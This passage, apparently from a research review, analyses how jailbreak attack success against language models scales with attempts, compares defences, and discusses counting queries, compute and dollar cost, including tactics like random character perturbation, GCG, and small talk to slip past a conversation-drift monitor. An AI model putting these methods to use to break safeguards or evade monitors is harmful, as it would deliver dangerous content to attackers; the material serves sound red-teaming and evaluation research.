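A tester doesn't need a new experiment for every value of *N*. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues made *M* = 100 calls for each request, stored the results, and calculated ASR@N for every smaller budget. If *k* of the *M* responses were successes, the chance that a random selection of *N* of them contains at least one success is

1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*)

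where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If fewer than *N* responses were failures, the chance is 1. The average over all requests is the estimate of ASR@N.

Suppose 2 of 100 responses were successes. For *N* = 10 the formula gives 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 19%. A simpler estimate puts the measured rate of 0.02 into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This gives 18% for ten calls, which is close, but only 87% for 100 calls, even though the attack succeeded twice in the 100 calls measured.

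The formula works only if the tester keeps calling the model after a success. If the tester stops at the first success, on call 100, the record holds 99 failures and one success. If those calls were drawn in random order, the success would come after about 50 on average, so the attack would look about twice as fast as it was.

The uncertainty in the curve is harder to estimate than the curve itself. The common bootstrap method resamples the stored results many times and reports the range of the resulting estimates. When Zhang and colleagues tested it by simulating 100 requests with a true ASR@100 of 63.4%, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value in only 4% of the simulated experiments. The interval is too low because resampling can drop the only success recorded for a hard request but cannot add one to a request that had none.

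The formula also works only up to *M* calls. To estimate the chance of success with ten times as many, a tester has to assume something about the shape of the curve.

### The power law of 2024

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced the attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* and claimed that its success follows a power law. Their program sent each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times with random changes to the letters and capitalisation, and people reviewed every apparent success. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 attempts per request, it succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude. These models are long out of date, but the experiment is still useful for showing how success grew with the number of attempts, *N*.

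On three of the models, the random changes raised the success rate with 500 calls per request to between 3.5 and 22 times that of the unchanged text. Success also depended on randomness in the model's responses. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful candidate again, it worked only about 20% of the time.

They fitted the results with

−log(ASR@N) = *a* *N*^(−*b*)

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If *b* is 0.3, for example, ten times as many calls halve the left-hand side. An ASR of 25% then grows to 50%, 71% and 84% with each tenfold increase in calls. Every tenfold increase helps, but by less and less once the rate is high.

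Forecasts of the text attack's success rate at 10,000 calls, based on only the first 1,000, were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points. They were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break, and the measured curve for GPT-4o bent slightly away from the straight line, towards faster success. Both were early signs that the power law might not hold exactly.

### How exponentials average to a power law

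For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how the average over requests can still fall slowly. After *N* attempts, the attacker has probably broken the requests with success rates well above 1/*N* and probably not those with rates well below it, so the unbroken share is roughly the share with rates below 1/*N*.

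Suppose 40% of requests have success rates below 1 in 100, 20% below 1 in 1,000 and 10% below 1 in 10,000. The unbroken share then halves with every tenfold increase in calls, which is a power law with exponent *b* of about 0.3. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent *b* if the density of success rates *p* near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1). They also proved that, under mild conditions, the density must have this form for the average to follow that power law.

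They checked this against the data of Hughes and colleagues. On each request, the chance of failure fell exponentially with repeated attempts, and most models had enough very resistant requests to produce the power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where success had grown faster than a power law. The attack had broken every request to that model within its budget, so no long tail of resistant requests slowed the growth in average success.

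### Three forecasts for larger budgets

An experiment with 100 calls per request reveals little about the requests least likely to succeed. A request with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 will fail all 100 calls 99% of the time, so its results will usually be identical to those of a request that can never succeed. Forecasts for more calls per request therefore depend on what the forecaster assumes about very low success rates, and in 2026 researchers made three different assumptions.

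Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. For large *N* this gives a power law:

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(*α* + *β*)/Γ(*β*)] *N*^(−*α*)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Their preferred forecast avoids the constant in brackets by starting from the measured success rate after *n* calls:

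1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) (*n*/*N*)^*α*

If an attack succeeds on 70% of requests within 100 calls and *α* is 0.3, the share of requests not yet broken falls from 30% to 15% at 1,000 calls, which gives an ASR of 85%.

Feng and colleagues tested the Beta method on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They collected 10,000 results for each request, used 100 of them to forecast ASR@1000, and compared the forecast with the full data. The average error was 1.7 percentage points. Forecasts that reused each request's measured rate were off by 12 points, because a request with no success in 100 calls is given a zero chance of success however many attempts are made. The Beta method's largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%, and most of its other errors were also underestimates.

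The exponent can matter more than the success rate on a single call. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted distributions put the success rate per call at about 27% for a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts and about 15% for random character changes. By 15 calls the random changes had overtaken the trained model, and at 1,000 calls they led by 93% to 75%. Anyone comparing the attacks on one call would therefore choose the weaker one for an attacker who can make many calls.

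Under a Beta distribution no request has a rate of exactly zero, so the ASR eventually reaches 100%. If a share *π* of requests can never succeed, the curve levels off at 1 − *π* instead, and Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula for that case. The original Beta assumption passed statistical checks for 9 of the 12 combinations. The other three had too many requests with rates near 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues also got a poor fit when they applied a Beta distribution plus a share of unbreakable requests to their attack on SAGE, the defence that has the target model check a request before answering. The fit gave an ASR@100 of 55% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with a measured 67%, so they made no forecast beyond 100 calls. Their fitting method differed from that of Feng and colleagues, which may explain part of the error.

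Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that a strong attack can do much better than a power law. They added adversarial text to each request and then sampled many responses. (They call this prompt injection, although the attacker here is the user.) Their formula is

1 − ASR@N ≈ *C* *N*^(−*ν*) e^(−*μN*)

The term *μ* describes the most resistant requests. If some requests have success rates arbitrarily close to zero, *μ* is zero and the formula is a power law. If even the hardest request has at least a 1% chance on every call, *μ* is about 0.01. The exponential factor then makes little difference for the first few dozen calls but dominates after a few hundred. Halder and colleagues call this change a crossover.

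*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using two methods of writing the adversarial text and requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, according to its abstract. Under attack, the curve for the small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct clearly departed from a power law, while the curve for a stronger commercial model, which Halder and colleagues name as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to one. They also built a theoretical model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which short adversarial texts produce a power law and long ones an exponential. This theoretical model offers a possible explanation for the two patterns, but the evidence that they occur comes from the experiments.

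Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both accounts. He assumes that the rates are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Extremely low rates are then rarer than any power law requires, so the exponent has no fixed value and keeps growing with *N*. In his measurements, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two calls to above 2 after several hundred. The log-normal assumption comes from a physical analogy in which each request has its own barrier and each random variation adds another of random height.

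Biroli fitted this model to 100 variations of each of 400 AdvBench requests and tested the forecasts with 10,000 variations on two small Qwen models. His forecasts of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method. On the smaller model the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 calls and diverged only when fewer than one request in a thousand remained unbroken, a difference few defenders would care about. On the larger model they diverged earlier.

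### Is the crossover real?

Biroli attributes the crossover to the hardest request in each test set. Once the attacker has probably broken all the others, the remaining chance of failure comes from that request, and for a single request this chance falls exponentially with repeated attempts. To support this, he drew random subsets of his requests. Each subset followed the general curve until the remaining chance of failure came from its hardest request, which happened at larger budgets in larger subsets.

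Biroli did not rerun the attacks of Halder and colleagues. Most of his experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires access to the model's parameters, though he found the same structure with character changes. He therefore says only that the crossover is consistent with a finite test set. The Llama 3 8B curve supports this explanation because it also steepened after the attack had broken every request, and that attack used random character changes with no adversarial text.

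The two explanations are hard to tell apart on a fixed list of requests, because some request on it always has the lowest success rate. A tester can distinguish them by adding more requests. If the crossover then moves to larger budgets, the size of the list caused it, but if it does not move, the attack has given even the hardest requests a minimum chance of success.

A judge's mistakes can also create such a minimum, because a judge that sometimes accepts harmless answers gives every request a small chance of success on each call. This seems to have affected Biroli's results. With his main judge, the curve for the smaller Qwen model began to turn exponential at about 100 calls, but a human check found that only 14% of the answers this judge flagged were harmful. With a stricter judge, whose flags were correct 79% of the time, the fitted curve for the same model turned exponential at about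 20,000 calls, beyond the range of the experiment. Biroli's forecasts stayed accurate with the stricter labels, so his case against a fixed exponent doesn't depend on the lenient judge.

| | Assumption about success rates | Unbroken share as *N* grows | Range of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Beta distribution | Falls as a power law | Forecasts from 100 to 1,000 calls, two target models |
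| Halder and colleagues | Under a strong attack, no request has a rate near zero | Falls as a power law, then exponentially | Models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, two attack methods |
| Biroli | Log-normal distribution | Falls ever more steeply, with no fixed exponent | Forecasts from 100 to 10,000 calls, two small models |

The Beta method has the broader record of success for tenfold extrapolations, but Biroli's model did better for hundredfold ones on the only two targets where anyone has compared them. Feng and colleagues left out the most expensive frontier models to save money, and Biroli tested only open models of up to 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well either method would forecast the success of attacks on the strongest current systems.

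### Why the success rate per call misleads

Developers often report the share of attack attempts that a defence stops. Zhang and colleagues show how little this can say about a persistent attacker. They sent each of 100 encoded requests 100 times to Gemma-2-9B, protected either by SAGE or by the separate classifier Llama Guard 3:

| Defence | Calls that failed | Successful calls out of 10,000 | Requests broken within 100 calls |
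|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.8% | 23 | 12 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 95.6% | 444 | 10 of 100 |

Llama Guard failed almost twenty times as often per call as SAGE. But its 444 failures were concentrated on 10 requests, which the attacker could break repeatedly, while SAGE's 23 were spread over 12. The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to rank the defences, but the results show that a much lower failure rate per call need not mean fewer broken requests.

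A defence can also make an attack less likely to succeed on each call without protecting many requests. SemanticSmooth paraphrases a request several times and takes a majority vote on the responses. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the encoded attack's success rate per call from 50% to 33%, but ASR@100 only from 95% to 93%. Results on Qwen were similar, but on Gemma ASR@100 fell from 97% to 54%. The experimenters gave SemanticSmooth's internal judge the unencoded request, which a real defender would not have, so the defence may do worse in practice.

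### When a hundred calls are one attempt

All these calculations assume that each call is a new attempt with a fresh chance of success. This can happen if the attacker changes the text at random, or if the target model or its defence responds differently to the same text each time. If neither happens, a hundred calls repeat the same attempt and are no more likely to succeed than one.

Zhang and colleagues found this fault in their own work. Their encoding always produced the same text, and they had set the target's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. The stored responses differed only because of small numerical effects in the software running the model. Each response was genuine and looked normal, so reading them could not have revealed the problem. The researchers raised the temperature to 1 and reran all the experiments.

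As a simple check, they recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of calls, then reporting the median over all requests. In their corrected main experiments, this median was between 0.97 and 1. A low median may indicate a fault but doesn't prove one, because a filter that blocks every call with the same sentence also produces identical responses. Counting the distinct inputs too helps distinguish the two cases.

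Comparing the two temperatures also shows how much of an attacker's success comes from randomness in the defence. The table gives the number of requests, out of 100, that the attacker broke within 100 calls, first at temperature 1 and then at temperature 0:

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 → 83 | 98 → 86 | 97 → 74 |
| SAGE | 59 → 16 | 17 → 1 | 12 → 0 |
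| SelfDefend | 21 → 13 | 20 → 16 | 21 → 17 |

SelfDefend uses a separate model, always at temperature 0, to check whether a request is harmful, so its verdict on a given text hardly changes. SAGE has the target itself do the check, so resending the same text rarely changes the verdict when the target runs at temperature 0. Temperature also affects what the target tends to write, but the undefended rows show that this explains only part of SAGE's drop. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to keep the safety check separate and deterministic, but they did not measure how many harmless requests such a check would refuse.

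Defenders can also try to remove the attacker's variations by standardising the text before anything reads it. Zhang and colleagues converted all letters to lower case and cleaned up unusual characters and spacing. All 100 variations of each request remained distinct because their letters were still scrambled. The cleanup also raised the attack's success rate per call on undefended Llama from 11% to 15%, probably because the cleaner text was easier to understand.

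### Attacks that learn from responses

In a response-adaptive attack, the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. Write *h*ₜ for the chance that attempt *t* succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed. The chance of success within *B* calls is then

1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*_B)

For best-of-N sampling on one request, every *h* equals *p*, so this becomes the earlier formula. The response-adaptive attacker who wanted a banana bread recipe failed three times while finding the blocked word and then succeeded, so the four values of *h* are 0, 0, 0 and 1. One success in four calls looks like a 25% success rate, but best-of-N sampling at that rate would succeed within four calls only 68% of the time. The values can also fall, as they did for PAIR, whose attacker model did best in its first attempts and began to repeat itself in long streams.

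However, a falling success rate over a whole test does not prove that an attacker has stopped learning, because the easy requests tend to succeed first and drop out. In the invented set where half the requests have a success rate of 0.02 per call and half can never succeed, the first call succeeds 1% of the time. After 100 failures, a request is probably one of the impossible ones, and the next call has only a 0.23% chance of success. Best-of-N sampling therefore seems to get worse, although the attack has not changed. To measure what feedback adds, a tester has to compare the attacks with and without it on the same requests at the same budget.

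The formula for stored responses doesn't work for these attacks either, because it treats the attempts as interchangeable. The seventh candidate may exist only because of the first six refusals, so a random selection that includes the seventh without the others describes an impossible attack. Instead, the tester can run the attack several times from the beginning and record the call on which each run first succeeds. The share of runs that succeed by call *B*, averaged over requests, estimates ASR@B. If the runs share no memory, the tester can apply the formula to whole runs instead of single calls, with *M* as the number of runs. An attack that carries a library of strategies from one request to the next needs more care, because even its results on different requests depend on each other.

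Biroli excludes iterative attacks such as PAIR from his model for the same reason. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* covers them, along with genetic search, sampling and optimisation-based attacks, and fits all four types with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. But that curve relates success to the attacker's computation instead of the number of target calls, so its parameters cannot replace *α*, *ν* or *μ* in a forecast of ASR@N.

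## What should count as a query, and whose queries should be added up?

The meaning of ASR@B depends on what counts towards the budget *B*. Two attacks may each call the target model 20 times, while one also calls other models hundreds of times. Researchers disagree about how to count the extra calls, and about whether the resources an attack uses should affect how a defence is judged.

### Whether a defence can be broken, and at what price

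Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. They accept that security can rest on computational difficulty, as it does in encryption, but only if breaking the defence would take more computation than current technology can deliver.

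Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, take the opposite approach and borrow from classical security the idea of a "work factor", the computational effort an attacker must spend to break a system. They imagine asking two models for a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other complies on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models an ASR of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort. Real attackers have limited resources, so a defender may gain as much by making attacks require more effort as by making them fail more often.

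Under the worst-case view, a single feasible break refutes the claim that a defence is robust. The work-factor view helps a developer find out which attackers a defence would deter, or whether an update has made attacks harder. A developer choosing between two imperfect defences needs the work-factor view, since both would fail the worst-case test. But the measured effort is only that of the easiest attack someone has tried. A better attack may take far less, so the measurement gives an upper limit on the effort a skilled attacker would need, not a lower one.

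*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could base a decision on the time an attack takes. A red team paid to attack the system tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer plots the hours each member spends against the number of requests fulfilled, counting an account ban as extra hours. Experts then estimate how long a novice would be willing to spend on causing harm, with and without the assistant. If getting past the safeguards takes 40 hours and the answers save only 10, the novice is better off not using the assistant.

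The weak point of this method is its estimates of what people would be willing to spend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper on preventing severe harm from AI, notes that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

### Calls to the target model

In *Fair ASR*, He and colleagues count one target call for every independently generated response, including refusals, blocked replies, failed generations and warm-up calls. A batch request for ten samples counts as ten target calls. They use this as their main measure because every attack without access to the model's internals has to make target calls, and because testers can count them directly.

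The count also depends on where in the system the tester takes it. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) reports the number of model calls per prompt under several defences for a model that reads both images and text. With only a guard classifier in front, the model received fewer than one call per prompt on average, because the guard never forwarded the prompts it blocked. SemanticSmooth, the defence that paraphrases a request and takes a vote, made ten calls to other models for each prompt. In both cases the attacker sent one message and got one reply. A tester measuring the attacker's effort should therefore count the messages sent to the defended system, and treat the calls inside it as part of the defence's overhead.

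Equal numbers of target calls can still require different amounts of computation. A model must process a new prompt before it can answer, but it can store that work and reuse it for further answers to the same prompt. Biroli writes the cost of sending *N* variations and sampling *M* responses to each as

cost = *N*(*r* + *M*)

where *r* is the cost of processing a prompt, measured in responses. If *r* is 4, then 100 units of computation buy either 20 variations with one response each or 10 variations with six responses each. The second plan makes 60 target calls and the first only 20.

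Biroli proves that an attacker should use a new variation each time if every response counts equally toward the attacker's limit. Several responses to one variation tend to succeed or fail together, so they add less than the same number of responses to different variations. When computation is the limit, repeating a prompt is better only if the computation saved on processing outweighs that loss. The best attack can therefore depend on whether the limit is measured in responses or computation.

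### Calls to attacker models and judges

Some attacks make few target calls because they do most of their work elsewhere. *JailbreakSkill* (2026), which introduces an attack that reuses strategies across requests, lists the average number of other calls made for each request. These figures come from the first of its two test stages:

| Attack | Writing, rewriting and pruning | Judge | Safety filter |
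|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 7.2 | 7.6 | None |
| TAP | 38.8 | 5.9 | None |
| ReNeLLM | 26.5 | 5.9 | 24.7 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 17.6 | 8.1 | None |
| JailbreakSkill | 3.1 | 4.0 | None |

TAP made five times as many calls as PAIR to write and prune its attempts, but fewer calls to the judge. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside another task, passes each rewrite through a filter before sending it. If the filter no longer classifies the rewrite as harmful, the attacker model rewrites the request again. Counting only target calls would leave out these rejected drafts.

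Calls to a judge model count as part of the attack when the attacker uses the verdict to choose the next attempt or decide when to stop. If researchers use a second judge only to score the finished results, they should list its calls under the evaluation. A real attacker can also read the answers themselves instead of using a judge model, which takes human time.

Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Break Me If You Can*, report an attack that needs 7.9 queries per success, averaged over eleven models. It searches a tree of conversations, adding missing words from the harmful request as it goes, and gets the target model to write the attempts. According to the main text, the 7.9 includes calls to a small model that repairs badly formatted output, but excludes calls to the judges. According to the appendix, it includes only calls to the target. The attack also starts from a response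 that it obtains once from each target and reuses for every request, so the queries needed to get that response are spread over the whole test. The counts for rival attacks include calls to attacker models but again exclude judges.

The appendix gives an estimated total, including judge calls, of about 104 calls per success with the three judges used in the experiment, or 41 with a single judge. Both estimates look too high. They are based on twelve judge calls per target call, but in the published algorithm each judge reads one response at a time, so three judges can make at most three calls per target call. The total is therefore at most about 33, or 18 with one judge. Even so, the full count is about four times the headline figure.

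### Gradient attacks and substitute models

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an attack from 2023, adds a short string to a request and improves it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nasr and colleagues say it uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a string of only 20 tokens. For each candidate string, the attacker calculates how likely the model is to begin its reply with a compliant phrase. The model doesn't write a reply, so these queries are not target calls as He and colleagues define them.

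Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG with 128 candidates per step and counted each step as one query. Their budget of ten queries therefore covers up to 1,280 candidate evaluations, plus the gradient calculations. The 256,000-query version evaluates 200 times as many candidates as the ten-query version, although the reported query counts differ by a factor of 25,600.

An attacker who lacks the target's parameters can run GCG on an open substitute model and send the target only the finished strings. When Ehghaghi and colleagues did this against Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded on 15% of requests within ten steps. Nearly all the computation runs on the attacker's own hardware. The target's provider cannot see it, but the attack still requires it, so a report should list calls to substitute models separately from target calls.

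### Tokens and computation

Counting tokens captures differences in length that counting calls misses. In *For Research Purpose Only*, He and Li (2026) describe a two-stage attack that avoids repeated attempts but opens with about 9,000 tokens of fixed conversation. They add up the visible input and output tokens of every call to the attacker model, target and judge, including retries. This total omits the hidden reasoning that some models produce before answering, so for one target they compare the total with the usage the provider reports.

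Token counts depend heavily on the mix of attacks in a test. In *Blind, Not Weak*, the number of calls each defence needed stayed stable whichever experiments were averaged, but the number of tokens changed by a factor of two to three.

Ehghaghi and colleagues convert everything into floating-point operations (FLOPs), using a standard approximation for one pass through a model:

FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

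They count a gradient calculation as about twice that amount, with a further allowance for GCG, and add up the computation used by the target, attacker model and judge. Unlike running time, this measure doesn't depend on the hardware. It also shows how much the computation per step can differ between attacks. With ten steps for each of 200 requests, GCG took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, while PAIR and an attack using ready-made templates took 0.5 to 1 hour.

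The total can depend more on the judge than on the target. Against a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the template attack had succeeded on half the requests after an average of 8.2 trillion operations. By the formula, a 250-token answer from that model takes only about 0.25 trillion. Nearly all the rest must have come from the judge, which had 8 billion parameters. A tester who chose a smaller judge would make the target appear to take much less computation to break.

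The formula for the target also uses only response length. This is reasonable for short prompts, but it would miss most of the target's computation in an attack like He and Li's, where the model has to process thousands of tokens before responding.

He and colleagues object to using FLOPs as the only measure. Companies rarely disclose the size of their commercial models, so outsiders have to guess the target's share of the FLOPs. The components also aren't interchangeable, because buying more computing power for an attacker model doesn't raise the number of messages a provider will accept. Two attacks with the same FLOPs may therefore differ greatly in how visible they are to the target's provider. Reporting the components separately avoids this problem, and anyone who needs a single total can still calculate it.

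### Money

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the dollar cost of jailbreaking models on sale in July 2026. They combined known jailbreak techniques at random and looked for "universal" jailbreaks, defined as combinations that work on at least 75% of the requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding one cost an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are the total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, so they include the money spent on combinations that failed.

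A second estimate shows how much the price depends on how the attacker tests combinations. To be confident that a combination meets the 75% threshold, the attacker must try it on about 103 requests. The attacker can reduce the average by first trying each combination on eight requests and dropping it if fewer than half succeed. If one combination in ten passes this screen, the average falls to 17.5 attempts per combination (8 + 0.1 × 95). For cyberattacks on Gemini, screening reduced the estimated price from $6,200 to $581 with the same model and set of combinations.

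Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They state with 95% confidence that, if one exists, finding it would cost an attacker at least $14,200. That minimum applies only to an attacker who draws at random from the same pool of techniques. The test excluded response-adaptive attacks, which might find a jailbreak outside the pool at a higher or lower cost.

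### Human time and development

The dollar prices are also for an attacker who already has the researchers' toolkit of 67 techniques. Timm and colleagues therefore regard them as a fair comparison between models but not as the absolute price for someone starting from nothing. Experts who chose combinations by hand needed far fewer calls for each success than random search did. They found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok among 500 combinations, while random search found 63 among 1,000. The price estimates are for random search and do not include the value of an expert's time.

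Nasr and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared people with their automated search. A program can make many more attempts than a person in the same time, so counting queries before the first success favours people. Their competition offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges, or $500 per challenge. That was the organisers' cost, and it doesn't show how many hours the participants spent.

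AI agents have made part of the development work cheap. He and Li gave a coding agent a short description of their attack's principles, and it built a working version in each of five runs, for roughly 200,000 tokens and $3 a run. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used several agents to turn 30 published attacks into working code, in an average of 28 minutes each. On average, the success rates came within 5.7 percentage points of the published ones. These figures cover rebuilding attacks that had already been described, and leave out the abandoned ideas and failed trials involved in inventing them, which papers seldom record.

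### A worked example with 100 requests

Suppose two attack methods are tried on the same 100 harmful requests, and each succeeds on 60. Method A first makes 2,000 calls to the target model to find one input that works for many requests, then uses that input once on each request. Method B starts from scratch on each request. It makes an average of 6 calls on the requests where it succeeds and gives up after 20 calls on the others.

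| Target calls | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the reusable input | 2,000 | 0 |
| The 60 requests that succeed | 60 | 360 |
| The 40 requests that fail | 40 | 800 |
| Total | 2,100 | 1,160 |
| Total per success | 35 | 19.3 |

A paper could truthfully report that Method A needs one call per request and Method B needs six calls per successful attack. Method A would then appear to need one-sixth as many calls as Method B, but when all calls are counted, it needs nearly twice as many.

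For 1,000 requests at the same success rates, the order changes again. Method A makes 3,000 calls for 600 successes, or 5 per success. Method B makes 11,600 calls for 600 successes, still 19.3 per success. Method B makes fewer calls in total than Method A up to about 189 requests, where the totals are equal, and more calls beyond that.

### Counting the failures

More than two-thirds of Method B's calls went to requests on which it never succeeded. An attacker can't avoid these calls, because nobody knows in advance which requests will fail. He et al. therefore count the full call budget for every failure when they calculate the average number of target calls, which is 11.6 per request for Method B.

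Averaging queries over successful attacks alone can make a resistant model look weak. In the tables of Kulshreshtha and colleagues, PAIR succeeded on 49.2% of requests to GPT-5.1 and 3.7% of requests to Claude Opus 4.5, yet it needed 52.7 queries per success against GPT-5.1 and only 28.4 against Claude. The average for Claude was lower because the few successes came fairly quickly and the calls spent on all the other requests were left out.

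Medians have the same problem. Nasr and colleagues report a median of 73.5 queries to break GPT-5 Mini protected by Spotlighting, but this leaves out the 53% of scenarios that the search failed to break within its limit of 800. If they had included these failures, the median would have been above 800.

The number of calls used on failed requests also depends on when the attacker gives up. If Method B allowed 100 calls per request and broke no additional requests, its total would rise from 1,160 to 4,360 calls, or about 73 per success. All the extra calls would go to the 40 requests it failed to break. A report should state the stopping rule along with the number of calls.

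### Spreading one-off costs

If an attack has a one-off cost *F*, a cost *c* for each request and a success rate *p*, then over *n* requests the average cost per success is

(*F* + *cn*) / (*pn*)

For Method A, *F* is 2,000, *c* is 1 and *p* is 0.6. As *n* grows, the average approaches *c*/*p*, or about 1.7 calls. An attacker with a single request would have to run the whole search, making 2,001 calls for a 60% chance of success.

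Timm and colleagues' prices are one-off costs of this kind. A universal jailbreak that costs $278 to find adds $278 to the cost of a request if it is used once, but 28 cents per request if it is used 1,000 times. If the attacker shares it, the next user may pay nothing for the search. This weakens the argument that a high work factor protects a model, because only one attacker needs to be willing to pay. The cost per request also depends on how long the jailbreak keeps working. If the developer blocks Method A's input after 100 requests, the attacker has to pay for another search.

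Authors who average one-off calls over their test set should therefore report the total number of calls and the number of requests that shared them. *JailbreakSkill* adds only 0.23 calls per request for analysing failures and another 0.23 for improving its stored strategies, but those figures would be higher if fewer requests shared the calls. Readers who know the total can recalculate the average for an attacker with ten requests or ten thousand.

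### Conversations of several turns

An attack may spread a request over several messages, each of which looks harmless. If every conversation has five turns and the attack succeeds on the last turn of the third conversation, the attacker has made 3 attempts and 15 target calls. Counting conversations would understate the number of calls by a factor of five compared with an attack that sends single messages, so ASR@B should count this success at *B* = 15. The protocol of He and colleagues doesn't yet cover such attacks, since each of its target calls contains only the current prompt.

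Kulshreshtha and colleagues count every turn as a query, including harmless ones. One version of their attack adds small talk about the weather or cooking to get past a monitor that checks whether a conversation is drifting towards harm. The small talk raised the attack's success rate against the monitor from 26% to 43%, but it also roughly doubled the number of queries, to between 14 and 18. A tester who left out the small talk would undercount the queries needed to evade the monitor.

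Later turns also take more computation, because the model processes the whole conversation each time. If every message and reply has 250 tokens, the model's input is 250 tokens on the first turn and 2,250 on the fifth, for a total of 6,250 over all five turns. Five separate messages would total 1,250. Reusing stored computation from earlier turns reduces the work but not the number of target calls.

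Each of Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' simulated conversations counts as one target call, because the attacker sends the whole conversation as a single long prompt. A search can also branch from a real conversation. When an attacker tries three different fifth messages after the same four turns, the total is seven calls if the system accepts a saved history, and fifteen if the attacker has to restart each conversation.

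Queries are also harder to count for agents, because one attack can set off a series of model calls as the agent reads files and uses tools. In the AgentDojo experiments of Nasr and colleagues, for example, a single piece of planted text may have led to many model responses. Testers should report the number of complete agent runs, which is how many chances the attacker had, and list the model calls separately.

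## How should success and cost be reported together?

Suppose two attacks can each call the target model up to 20 times for each of 100 requests. The quick attack succeeds on 50 requests, always on the first call, and fails on the other 50. The slow attack succeeds on 60, always on the twentieth call. Which attack is better depends on how many calls the attacker can make, but the attack success rate within 20 calls (ASR@20), 50% against 60%, doesn't show this. Researchers have proposed curves, averages, frontiers and discounted scores to show success and cost together, and these measures can rank the same two attacks differently.

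### The curve and the average number of calls

The fullest option is to plot ASR@b for every budget *b* from 1 to *B*. The quick attack's curve is flat at 50%, while the slow attack's stays at zero until it jumps to 60% at the end. Readers can look up whatever budget they care about. In *Fair ASR*, He and colleagues report this curve together with the average number of target calls (ATC):

ATC_B = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢ(*B*)

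Here *c*ᵢ(*B*) is the number of calls made on request *i* up to and including the first success, or *B* if no call succeeded. The quick attack averages (50 × 1 + 50 × 20)/100 = 10.5 calls, and the slow attack averages 20.

The average adds nothing that isn't already in the curve. An attacker makes call *b* + 1 only on requests where the first *b* calls failed, so

ATC_B = Σ (1 − ASR@b), summed from *b* = 0 to *B* − 1

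with ASR@0 equal to zero. This is the area above the curve, and it mixes how early the successes come with how many requests fail. An attack that succeeded on every request, half the time on call 10 and half on call 11, would also average 10.5 calls. The average is therefore useful only beside the success rate.

The average also depends heavily on the call limit, *B*. If the limit rises to 200 calls and neither attack breaks any more requests, the quick attack averages 100.5 calls and the slow one 92. Their order has reversed, although neither attack has changed, because the quick attack has more failures and each one counts as 200 calls. In this example, the order switches at a limit of 115.

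For attacks that use a fixed list of *K* templates, He and colleagues report ASR@K but no average. They try each template once with the target's temperature at zero, and assume that repeating the list would add nothing. That is reasonable if the target always gives the same answer, but many deployed models vary their answers. An attacker could succeed more often against those models by sending the list again, and results from a single pass would then understate the attack's success rate.

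He et al. also grade how harmful the answers are, from 0 to 1, using the first successful response to each request or the last response if all failed. GPT-4o judged both success and harmfulness, with different instructions, and the two measures can differ. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, best-of-N sampling succeeded on 12% of requests but had an average grade of 0.252. The successes can account for at most 0.12 of that, so more than half came from answers that the success test rejected.

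### Frontiers of target calls and attacker calls

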